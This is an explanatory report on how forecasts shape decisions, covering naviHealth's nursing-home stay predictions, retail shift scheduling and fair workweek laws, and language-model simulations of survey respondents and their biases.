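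The plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human decisions they were promised. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August 2026, the plaintiffs replied that the company had waited too long. They had not yet asked the court to let the case proceed on behalf of all affected members.

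### What one patient is owed

One naviHealth training document told case managers how to respond if a nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the forecast was based on similar patients around the country, adjusted for how ill they were, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company told Ross and Herman that this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

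It is reasonable for insurers to compare a patient with similar patients, and doctors also rely partly on such comparisons to judge what care someone needs. Without them, some patients might get more care simply because they had persistent relatives or a nursing home that wanted the income. Treating similar patients alike is a form of fairness, and a forecast can help people notice when an insurer isn't doing so.

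Medicare patients are entitled to the care they need, even if they need more than most. A patient's claim to a 30th day doesn't become weaker because similar patients went home on day 17. A forecast is useful beforehand, for ordering a ramp or arranging home visits, but on day 17 a nurse can examine the patient instead. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who differed from similar patients in having a prescription for intravenous medicine for another 16 days.

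Other cases have no such clear answer. Suppose a woman who lives alone can walk across a room but is unsteady. Her therapist thinks another week in the nursing home would prevent a fall, and the insurer's physician thinks home visits would be enough. Medicare's criteria can allow either opinion. The experience of similar patients is relevant, especially if records show how many fell after going home. But someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable to save the cost of a week's care, and which side should have to prove its case.

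The former employees said naviHealth expected case managers to justify any stay beyond the predicted date, and that succeeding too often hurt their performance records. An insurer could instead require its physician to explain, based on the patient's current condition, why payment should end. The insurer would then pay for more nursing home days, some of them unnecessary.

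## Staff scheduling from forecasts of customer demand

Many shops and restaurants forecast how many customers will come in each hour and set their staff's hours to match. This keeps wage costs low and queues short. But when the forecast changes, so do working hours, and a part-time worker may lose a day's pay at a few hours' notice. In a randomised trial at the clothing retailer Gap, stores with steadier schedules sold more. Several American cities now make large employers pay for late changes.

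### How a forecast becomes a shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how retailers usually plan staff hours. The finance department takes a store's sales or visitor numbers from the same week of the previous year and adjusts them for the weather and recent trends. A formula then converts the expected customers into hours of work, which become the store's labour budget. Scheduling software assigns these hours according to when staff can work, first to full-time staff and then to part-timers, who share the rest. The store manager can then change the schedule by hand.

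To plan a day, the software needs a forecast for each time slot and a staffing ratio, such as one worker for every 20 customers an hour. A program called an optimiser then searches for the cheapest set of shifts that gives every slot enough workers. The ratio involves judgement, because a firm that wanted shorter queues might choose one worker for every 15 customers.

Suppose a shop expects 60 customers an hour on Thursday afternoon and schedules three people. On Thursday morning the forecast falls to 40. Two people are now enough, so the manager cancels the third person's four-hour shift. At £12 an hour, the shop saves £48. The worker loses that pay, as well as the £30 she has already paid for childcare and can't get back.

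| What happens | Shop's wage cost | Worker's childcare cost | Worker's pay minus childcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works the shift | £48 | £30 | £18 |
| The shop cancels before she books childcare | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| The shop cancels after she books childcare | £0 | £30 | −£30 |

The cancellation leaves her £48 worse off, not £78, because she would have paid for childcare even if she had worked. With earlier notice, she would have been only £18 worse off. The other £30 is the cost of telling her late. The optimiser leaves this out because it counts only the shop's wages.

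The result also depends on rounding. If the new forecast were 41 customers, the ratio would require a third worker and she would keep her shift. A difference of one customer an hour is probably much smaller than the forecast's usual error.

Store managers may have little freedom to spare her. At Gap, when a store went over its labour budget, the whole district got an email with that store highlighted in red. As at naviHealth, a forecast had become a target for staff. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as it was for the shop that baked too few loaves. An understaffed store loses sales, and the lower figures justify another small labour budget the next year. Williams and colleagues think this keeps retail sales lower than they could be.

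Customers cause less of the variation in working hours than retailers tend to assume. At Gap, week-to-week changes in visitor numbers explained only 30% of the variation in paid hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed deliveries and promotions after the stores had published their schedules. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by company leaders and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare for it. Poor forecasts may also explain some of the remaining variation, since a store that staffs for a rush that never comes will have more paid hours than its visitor numbers would predict.

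### Sleep, distress and family life

The Shift Project, run by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett, surveys workers at large American shops and restaurant chains. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2018) uses answers collected in 2016 and 2017 from 27,792 hourly workers at 80 companies. Schneider and Harknett recruited them through Facebook advertisements aimed at those companies' employees, and weighted the answers so that the respondents' characteristics matched those of similar workers in government data.

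About a third of the workers received their schedules less than a week ahead. In the previous month, about 13% had lost a shift with less than 24 hours' notice, and 26% had worked on call, keeping time free for a shift that the employer could cancel. Half had worked a "clopening", closing the store at night and opening it less than 11 hours later.

Workers who had lost a shift at short notice were worse off on all three of the study's measures of wellbeing. According to the Shift Project's own summary of the research, 64% of them reported psychological distress, compared with less than half of other workers, after adjustment for pay, usual hours, family circumstances and other differences. They were also more likely to sleep poorly (82% against 72%) and to be unhappy (43% against 26%).

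These gaps don't show how much harm the cancellations did, because Schneider and Harknett surveyed each person only once. A manager may give the worst shifts to people she considers unreliable, and some of them may be unreliable because they are already depressed or sleeping badly. The researchers also compared workers within the same company, which removes differences between employers but not differences in how a manager treats her own staff.

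They then looked at why unstable schedules and distress go together. Conflict between work and home life statistically accounted for 76% of the link, and money problems for 42%. The two overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100%. The 76% figure is probably too high, because three of the four questions about conflict mentioned the person's work schedule. Someone with a bad schedule would be likely to agree with them almost by definition.

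Workers' schedules were more strongly related to their wellbeing than their wages were. Schneider and Harknett estimated that ending on-call shifts would reduce distress among the affected workers by 15 percentage points, while raising the minimum wage by $4 an hour would reduce it by 2 points. These estimates assume that each association is entirely causal, which is unlikely.

*Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) also linked unpredictable schedules to poor sleep, in a survey of more than 16,000 service workers. In Korean and European data, *Association between unpredictable work schedule changes and sleep disorders among wage workers* found that the risk of sleep disorders rose with exposure to unpredictable changes. But these surveys also can't separate the effects of schedules from those of other differences between workers.

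Schneider and Harknett (2019) suggest that a parent's schedule may affect children by reducing the family's income or time together, or by making the parent more stressed. In *Precarious Work Schedules and Population Health*, Harknett and Schneider (2020) report that parents with unpredictable schedules tend to have more complicated and informal childcare, and that their young children tend to have more behavioural problems.

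*Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) found that 56% of fathers and 39% of mothers among the Gap workers surveyed said they had cancelled an event or appointment important to their child in the previous three months because of their work schedule. Only 18% of the workers were parents and about a quarter were men, so the figure for fathers probably comes from a few dozen people at most.

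### The trial at Gap

Between November 2015 and August 2016, Williams and colleagues tested steadier schedules in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago. They randomly assigned 25 of the stores to treatment or control. The other three had helped develop the new practices and kept using them, so they were included in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and 9 control stores.

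Just before the trial, Gap ended on-call shifts and introduced two weeks' notice in all its American stores. The trial therefore shows what further changes added, not what longer notice or the end of on-call shifts achieved. Managers in the treatment stores agreed to try five more practices:

- using fewer different start and end times
- giving each person similar days and times every week
- offering a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week, though without a firm guarantee
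- letting staff swap shifts through a phone app
- adding staff at times when the store's data showed that it had too few (13 stores received these extra hours).

Gap's software kept producing schedules as before, and managers usually overrode part or all of them. Work became only slightly steadier under the new practices. With them, 41% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 46% without them. Average hours did not rise, although about half of the part-timers wanted more.

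The effect on sales was surprisingly large for such a small change. The 2018 report put the increase in median sales at 7%, while the later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), gives 3.3%. The treatment stores also used 1.8% less labour, so their productivity rose by 5.1%. These estimates include stores whose managers did not fully adopt the practices. The exact size of the effect is still uncertain because there were only nine control stores.

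The trial tested all five practices together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some of the extra sales may have come from the added staff, for whom Gap paid about $31,200. But the stores used less labour overall, so more staff can't easily explain the whole increase.

The benefits for workers were less impressive. They rated their sleep 6% to 8% better, or about 0.2 points higher on a four-point scale. Williams and colleagues found no clear average effect on conflict between work and family or on severe food insecurity, and the evidence on stress and money problems was mixed. Stress fell by 15% among parents, but the researchers examined several subgroups, which made them more likely to find a large effect by chance. Only 48% of workers answered the surveys. The trial is better evidence of cause than the Shift Project's surveys, but it mainly supports a small improvement in sleep.

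### Why sales could rise when schedules followed the forecast less closely

Gap's software planned staffing around expected sales, but sales also depend on who is working and how well they work. Treatment stores persuaded more of their visitors to buy and sold more expensive products, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*.

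Managers suggested several reasons. People who worked the same shift each week learned its particular tasks, such as which promotional signs to put up on Tuesdays. They were late less often because they could plan their buses and childcare. Fewer experienced staff left, although total turnover did not change. Managers also spent less time on schedules, and one needed an hour and a half instead of three or four hours. These explanations are plausible, but they rely heavily on interviews with managers who knew that their stores were trying something new.

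A small fall in sales can cost more than a firm saves on wages. Suppose a clothes shop has weekly sales of £10,000, keeps 40% of that after paying for the clothes, and spends £1,500 on wages. New software reduces the wage bill by 5%, saving £75. But if unsettled staff sell 3.3% less, the shop loses £330 in sales, and therefore £132 in profit. It is £57 a week worse off, but a manager who looks only at labour costs will think the software has worked.

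Gap's managers changed schedules that did not account for people's skills or need for regular hours. They were not trying to improve predictions of customer numbers, which overrides often make less accurate.

The trial is now ten years old, and its software could not even copy one week's schedule to the next. More accurate forecasts could make working hours steadier or less steady. If a shop can predict demand well two weeks ahead, it can publish a schedule and rarely change it. If it is mainly its same-day forecasts that improve, it will have more reasons to cancel shifts at the last minute. To avoid this, a firm could set its optimiser to add a cost for every late change. In the first example, that cost would be £30 for the wasted childcare.

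### Laws that charge for late changes

San Francisco passed a law on unpredictable schedules in 2014. By 2023, Seattle, New York City, Oregon, Philadelphia, Chicago and Los Angeles were among the places that had followed (Pickens and Sojourner, 2026, *Effects of FWW laws*). These "fair workweek" laws generally require employers to give notice of schedules, often two weeks, and to pay workers extra for later changes. Many also require employers to offer new hours to existing part-timers before hiring. Most cover only retail and food service, though Chicago's covers more kinds of work, according to the Shift Project (2026).

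In *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, Harknett, Schneider and Irwin found that Seattle's scheduling law made schedules more predictable and improved workers' happiness, sleep and economic security, but did not affect psychological distress. They compared 1,942 survey responses from Seattle with 15,747 from similar cities without such laws. This comparison is better evidence of cause than a single survey because a law changes many people's schedules at once, whatever their health. But Seattle was not chosen at random, and other changes in the city could have affected the results.

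The lack of an effect on distress could be consistent with the Shift Project's earlier estimates. Equitable Growth's *New study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reports that the share of Seattle workers with on-call shifts fell by 7 percentage points. If ending those shifts reduced distress by 15 points among the people affected, average distress among all workers would fall by about 1 point (0.07 × 15). The law's other effects might add to this, but the total could still be too small for a survey of this size to detect.

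Results from other places are also fairly encouraging. *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* used surveys from several cities and one state and found that the laws led to more notice, more rest between shifts and fewer last-minute changes. It found no evidence that employers cut back on other things in return.

Critics worry that fair workweek laws reduce the number of jobs. An opinion article in The Hill cites research in which affected employers offered fewer part-time jobs and put fewer people on each shift. *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (Pickens and Sojourner, 2025) tested the effect on employment in New York City's fast-food sector and found none. This result is a good reason to doubt predictions of large job losses, but it covers only one industry in one city. Employers could also keep the same number of workers and give some of them fewer hours.

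Misunderstanding seems to be a substantial reason some managers don't follow the rules. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* reports low compliance with the two-week notice requirement. Several managers in Seattle thought they could meet it by posting two weekly schedules together, even when the first week started only a few days later.

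### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty

No forecast will predict customer numbers perfectly, so somebody has to bear the consequences when it is wrong. Employers have good reasons to want flexible schedules. A café that schedules too many staff pays for idle time, and customers have to wait if it schedules too few. Wages make up an estimated 85% of the costs that a shop can control.

Some workers also want variable hours. More than half of the Gap workers were students, and 62% of part-timers with access to the shift-swapping app used it. In weeks when they did, they worked about an hour less than scheduled on average, so many were probably giving up shifts they didn't want, which is very different from having shifts taken away. But Schneider and Harknett cite a Federal Reserve survey in which half of workers preferred a stable job to a variable one that paid somewhat more, and 40% still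 preferred the stable job when the variable one paid a lot more.

A law can move the cost of uncertainty from workers to employers. Suppose the shop in the first example must decide two weeks ahead whether to offer the third shift. If Thursday is busy, the third worker will add £80 to profits before her wages of £48. If it is quiet, she will add nothing, so the shop will cancel her shift. Both outcomes are equally likely, and she must pay £30 for childcare in advance.

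If cancelling is free, the shop gains £32 half the time, or £16 on average. The worker receives an average of £24 in pay and spends £30 on childcare, so she loses £6. If the law requires the shop to pay her £24 when it cancels, the shop pays an average of £12 more. Its average gain falls to £4, and the worker gains £6. Their combined gain is £10 in both cases.

However, the law may also stop the shop from offering the shift. If the chance of a busy Thursday is 40%, the shop will lose an average of £1.60 by offering it, because it will pay the cancellation fee more often. The worker with a child is better off without the shift than with free cancellation, which would lose her an average of £10.80. But a student with no childcare to pay for would miss out on an average of £19.20 in pay. The law could let him agree to free cancellation in return for more shifts. Then the parent might feel that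 she had to agree too, in case the manager gave all the shifts to people who did.

A large chain can usually bear this cost better than its workers can. Its losses from quiet afternoons average out over thousands of shifts, while a part-timer may have only three shifts that week. The chain can also reduce the uncertainty by improving its forecasts and not moving promotions at the last minute. A small independent café can't spread its losses so easily, which is a reason to treat it more leniently. The laws in Seattle and Oregon cover only firms with more than 500 employees worldwide. Customers could also share the burden by paying slightly higher prices or waiting longer when the shop is busier than expected.

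## Simulated customers and forecasts of cultural taste

A company deciding whether to launch a new product, film or book has no past sales to base a forecast on, so it has traditionally surveyed people or trusted its executives' taste. Some companies now use AI models to simulate customers' answers. These simulations can predict a large population's average answers fairly well, at least on familiar questions, but they are much less reliable about particular groups. If a company drops a product because the forecast was too low, it never sees the sales that would have shown the mistake.

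### How a language model plays a customer

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers questions in the role of a person. A company writes a short description, called a persona, of each person it wants to represent, such as "woman, 34, lives in a city, has a degree". It then gives the model the persona and a survey question and tells it to answer as that person would. The company can ask for a rating from 1 to 5, the probability of each rating, or a reply in ordinary words that software converts into a rating. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of personas and adds up the answers, counting some more heavily if the personas don't match the population. If 240 of 1,000 simulated customers would buy the product, the forecast is 24%.

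A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on one real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and opinions, then completed surveys and experiments. To get a twin's answer to a question, the researchers gave a model the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. When the transcript didn't already contain the answer, the model had to infer it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

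### Who sells and uses simulations

Park is also the chief executive of Simile, a Californian company that sells this kind of simulation. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the American health company CVS Health used data from 400,000 of Simile's twins to look for ways to get patients to take their medicine. Simile's clients also include the consultancy Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront. In July 2026, Simile announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion. CVS's venture fund was among the investors, so CVS's use of the product is not independent evidence that it works.

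Simile's competitors include Aaru and Artificial Societies, and established research companies are moving into the same business. PureSpectrum (2025) announced that it would supply data for the synthetic survey panels offered by Qualtrics, a large survey software company. YouGov offers twins and has real panel members check the twins' answers. Ipsos is building and testing panels of twins with Stanford University.

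Gallup, which works with Simile, is more cautious. Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion. They think simulations could help test draft questions or model groups that are hard to survey. Early results were close enough to real answers to justify more research, particularly on topics the original interviews had covered.

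PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service* quotes a Simile post that calls deciding what to create, and for whom, "fundamentally human". But a client can easily let the forecast make that decision by dropping every product that appeals to less than a set share of simulated customers, such as 20%.

### How accurate the simulations are

Park and colleagues tested their twins on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later. The last column below divides each method's accuracy by the participants' own consistency:

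| Method | Answers predicted correctly | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Persona with only age, sex and similar details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin based on the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin based on the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

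The twins captured something about individuals, while the simple personas did hardly better than giving everyone the same answer. The table also shows why a high accuracy figure can be misleading. In Park and colleagues' study, a method that ignored every difference between people would have scored 75% on the relative measure. According to The Star, Simile's head of product says its responses are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the situation and population. A potential client should ask how accuracy is defined and what a crude guess would score on the same questions.

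The twins were no better than simple personas at predicting what people did in economic games played for real money. The twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. This matters to a company because buying is also a choice with real money, and people who say they would buy a product often don't.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), from Columbia University, was less favourable to twins. It reports 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job. The researchers based their twins on *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, and asked many of the same people new questions.

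The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average, where 1 would mean the twins perfectly reproduced the differences between people. On a separate measure of how close each answer was to the real one, twins scored 0.748, personas with only demographic details scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Hundreds of answers about someone's personality and preferences added almost nothing on this measure.

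The twins' individual errors did not fully cancel out. Their average answer, which is usually what a company cares about, typically missed the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people.

The two studies' results may differ partly because Park and colleagues' main survey is well known and covers topics similar to those in the interviews, while many of the Columbia questions were new. Park and colleagues also used a more recent model, though Peng and colleagues got no better results when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, which gives them an interest in good results. The Columbia team has made its data public, so others can check its findings.

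Simulations have done better at ranking products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) tested them against 57 consumer surveys. Tigre and Souto (2026) report in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* that GPT-4o achieved 90.2% of the highest correlation with human answers that could be expected, given that human surveys also vary. A company with 57 ideas and money for five could reasonably use such a simulation to narrow the list. But the simulation did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity, and the study warned against using it to analyse subgroups.

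In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the best simulated political poll they could, using GPT-5.4 and 1,000 simulated Americans. It missed the real figures by an average of 6.6 percentage points over 16 questions. The error was only 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters constantly ask about, but 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. An earlier version with GPT-5.2 was off by an average of 14.5 points on 52 questions about subjects such as health, education and technology.

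The three work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, so they have the opposite commercial interest to Simile's founders. One of their results is still useful to buyers, because Simile charges more for larger panels. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger panel reduces random variation in the answers, but it doesn't correct any mistakes the model makes about what people want.

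### Too little variety and too much stereotype

Simulated people tend to resemble each other more than real people do. In the Columbia tests, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated samples kept only about 24% of the variance in real answers to questions on topics such as ethics and immigration. Park and colleagues' best twins did better, with a standard deviation 87% as large as that of real answers, compared with 70% for simple personas.

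A simulation can match customers' average rating but get the spread of ratings wrong. Suppose 100 real customers rate a new spice mix from 1 to 5, and only those who choose 5 will buy it. Twenty choose 5 and the other 80 choose 2, so the average is 2.6. Among 100 simulated customers, 60 choose 3 and 40 choose 2. The average is again 2.6, but the forecast is that nobody will buy it. Products for minorities often get ratings like those of the real customers, because a few people like them very much and most don't want them.

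A second problem is that a model may portray a group as outsiders see it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explain why in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024). People who write online about everyday subjects rarely mention their identity, so sighted people, for example, write much of the text that mentions blind people. A model playing a blind customer may therefore give the answer a sighted person would imagine. Because its training favours likely responses, the model may also give much the same answer each time and so hide disagreements within the group. The researchers found evidence of both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities.

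Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured stereotyping in two Claude and two Llama models. They calculated how much of the variation in answers could be explained by the group a person belonged to, for both real and simulated people. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. In international data, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

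Companies often use surveys to decide which group to target. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The larger models' predictions were at least as stereotyped as the smallest model's. Irrelevant details of the prompt also affected the predictions, as they did with chat assistants' business forecasts. Reversing the order of the possible answers changed about 10% of the Claude models' predictions on the American questions.

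These results come from personas with only demographic details. Park and colleagues' best twins agreed with the real person slightly more often than with a stereotype based on that person's age, sex, race and politics. Simulations can also make groups too similar to each other, as the Verasight poll did with Democrats and Republicans. Its errors for the two parties were 13.8 and 11.7 points. A manager therefore can't correct a simulation by assuming that it always exaggerates the differences between groups.

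### A lean towards a few countries' values

Language models learn mainly from English text, and their answers tend to reflect the values of the places where it was written. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Tao and colleagues that compared five GPT models with international survey data. The models' values were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever cultural context the prompt specified.

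Newer models still have this problem. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice that three leading models gave on personal dilemmas with survey answers from ten countries. The advice generally gave more weight to personal choice, and less to family or community, than people in those countries did. The gap was largest in Nigeria, at more than twice the average. In Japan the advice gave too little weight to personal choice, apparently because the models relied on an old-fashioned stereotype of Japanese society. Telling a model which country a customer comes from changes its answers, but can replace one error with another.

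A similar pattern appears within the United States. Tigre and Souto cite 2023 research by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback were closest to the opinions of liberal, well-educated, richer and non-religious Americans. Peng and colleagues' twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income. Detailed personal information may reduce some of these disparities. In Park and colleagues' study, twins based on interviews and surveys had smaller gaps in accuracy by education and income than simple personas did, and almost no political lean. But all the participants were in the United States and were interviewed in English.

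### A festival product that the simulation rejects

Suppose a supermarket is considering a box of sweets for a religious festival. Preparing the product will cost £4,000, and each buyer will bring in £20 of profit before that cost, so the supermarket decides to sell it only if at least 200 customers would buy it. Of its 1,000 customers, 300 would buy the sweets, but its simulation of them predicts only 100 buyers. The supermarket drops the product and forgoes £2,000 in profit. The 300 customers shop elsewhere or go without, and some may decide that the supermarket isn't meant for people like them.

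The forecast could be wrong because the simulation contains the wrong mix of customers, which Tigre and Souto call "wrong WHO", or because it gives the wrong answers for them, which they call "wrong WHAT". Suppose that 400 real customers celebrate the festival, 75% of them want the sweets, and no other customers do. The supermarket based its personas on national statistics, so only 250 of its simulated customers celebrate. The model also underestimates how much the festival matters to these customers, so only 40% of them say they want the sweets.

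| | Customers who celebrate | Share of them who want the sweets | Expected buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 400 | 75% | 300 |
| Simulation | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Simulation with the right mix of customers | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Simulation with the right answers | 250 | 75% | 188 |

Correcting only one of the mistakes still leaves the forecast below 200. The supermarket can correct the mix from its own records, if it knows who its customers are. To correct the answers, it has to ask some real people who celebrate the festival.

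A correction that improves the forecast for customers overall can make it worse for some of them. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which a statistical adjustment based on human answers increased the error for women by 58.5% while reducing it for white Americans by 44.7%. The supermarket should therefore separately check the answers of people who celebrate.

The simulation could also have erred in the other direction. A model that assumes identity determines what people buy might predict that nearly everyone who celebrates will buy the sweets, including people who always make their own. The supermarket would then order too many and lose money, but it would learn from the unsold sweets that the forecast was wrong.

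### The case for simulating people nobody asked

The supermarket's old methods might have failed too. Its executives may know nothing about the festival, and their instincts have no accuracy score. An ordinary survey can also miss what small groups want. If a community makes up 2% of the population, a random survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members. If half of those 20 want a product, the true share in the community could plausibly be between about 28% and 72%. Many people also refuse to take part. Morris and colleagues estimate that between 0.5% and 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster contacts them.

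Simulation is cheap enough that companies can ask about products and groups they would never have paid to study. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research* presents the economist John Horton's argument that market research is essentially a prediction problem, and that organisations should simulate the effects of their decisions before making them. An executive who would otherwise have rejected a line of sweets without a second thought might see a forecast of even 100 buyers and ask whether the real number is higher.

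This is a strong argument for using simulations to find ideas that deserve a closer look, but a weaker one for using them to reject ideas, because the model often has the least reliable information about the groups that surveys reach least. A thousand simulated members of a small community can all repeat the same mistake, even though they may look like better evidence than 20 real members.

Interviewing members of the community and making twins of them would probably work better. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so 200 people would cost $12,000. Shorter interviews may be enough, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript only reduced accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. But a company that has found 200 people to interview could ask them about the sweets directly. Twins save money mainly when the company has many later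 questions, and Gallup is still testing how quickly twins go out of date.

For one product, a small survey can be informative. If the supermarket asked 50 randomly chosen customers and dropped the sweets when fewer than 10 wanted them, it would wrongly drop them only about 4% of the time. This assumes that all 50 reply and do what they say they will. Some won't, but a simulation that predicts survey answers has the same problem.

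### Why hits are hard to forecast

Films, music and books are also hard to forecast because people's choices depend on what other people choose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight groups and showed them how often people in their own group had downloaded each song.

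When people could see the download counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so. The eight groups also had different hits, although they started with the same songs and similar listeners. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th when people chose independently, first in one group and 40th in another.

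A typical panel of simulated customers resembles the people who chose independently, since each customer answers without seeing the others' answers. Even if the panel reproduced everyone's private taste perfectly, it would predict a middling result for "Lockdown". Park told The Star that Simile plans to develop simulations that run over time, which might show how popularity spreads. But a perfect simulation of the experiment would still produce different hits each time it ran, so a forecast for most songs would have to give a very wide range.

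The film industry already uses forecasting software. In 2020 Warner Bros. agreed to use a system from Cinelytic that estimates how much a film will earn and how much a particular actor would add in different countries. This could help a studio set a budget or choose between release dates, even if it can't identify the next surprise hit. In 2018 another company, ScriptBook, said that its software could have used the scripts of 62 films released by Sony to identify 22 of the 32 that failed at the box office. Judging that result also requires knowing how many of the other 30 films the software would have rejected. If it had rejected 20 of them, Sony would have lost most of its successes by following the software's recommendations.

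### Rejected works leave no sales to learn from

ScriptBook could test its software only on films that Sony had decided to make. Nobody knows how the scripts Sony turned down would have performed, so the test couldn't show whether the software would have identified the good ones among them.

Every company that uses forecasts to choose what to make has the same gap in its data. When a forecast is too high, the company launches the product, sees poor sales and can correct the software, but when a forecast is too low, it drops the product and has no sales data to reveal the error. Correcting only the errors it sees can make its choices worse.

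Suppose a publisher considers 30 books a year, each of which would sell 240 copies. It makes money on any book that sells at least 200, so all 30 are worth publishing. Its sales forecasting software is right about ten of them, 100 copies too low for another ten, and 100 too high for the last ten. Each year the publisher compares the forecasts for the books it published with their actual sales, and lowers all of the next year's forecasts by the average error.

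| Year | Forecasts for the three groups of ten | Books published | Average forecast for published books | Actual sales per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140, 240, 340 | 20 | 290 | 240 |
| 2 | 90, 190, 290 | 10 | 290 | 240 |
| 3 | 40, 140, 240 | 10 | 240 | 240 |

In the first year, the published books sell an average of 50 copies fewer than forecast, so the publisher lowers its forecasts by 50. This pushes the ten books with accurate forecasts below the threshold. By the third year, the forecasts for published books are exactly right, but the publisher is rejecting 20 of the 30 books it should publish. It no longer sees the cases in which the forecast was too low. This differs from the shop that baked too few loaves, where the software itself caused the low sales.

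Random errors in the model's forecasts would lead the publisher to reject a mixture of all kinds of books. But if the model underestimates demand for books aimed at the readers it has the least data on, the publisher will reject those books year after year and have no sales figures to show that the forecasts were too low. Training on the sales of published books may also lead the model to predict that these readers buy little.

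A publisher can test the software's rejections by occasionally publishing a few of those books, preferably chosen at random, and recording how they sell. A supermarket could do the same with festival sweets in two or three shops. These experiments cost money whenever the forecast was right, and a film studio can hardly spend $50 million to test its software. It could still track rejected scripts that other studios make, although those are unlikely to be typical of all the scripts it rejected.

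### How much evidence there is of cultural narrowing

There is very little direct evidence that forecasts have reduced the variety of films, music, books or products. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare what companies made before and after they adopted forecasts, or compare companies that adopted them with similar companies that did not. They would also need to know what each company rejected. The studies of simulated respondents show that the forecasts can contain errors that would disadvantage minorities, but they do not measure how often companies have dropped products because of those errors.

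Some experiments on AI and writing provide indirect evidence. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were more similar to each other. The experiment tested AI that suggests ideas, so a company that uses AI to choose between ideas might get a different result.

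Between 2000 and 2008, cheaper recording and distribution roughly tripled the number of new music releases. Nobody could reliably predict which songs people would like, so some that seemed unpromising became successful. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimate that this unpredictability made the new releases far more valuable to listeners than they would have been if the industry had already known which songs were best. An artist whom a label rejects because of a forecast can now release the music anyway, which limits the harm the forecast can do. A film-maker who needs a studio's money, or a shopper who wants a product on a supermarket shelf, has fewer alternatives.

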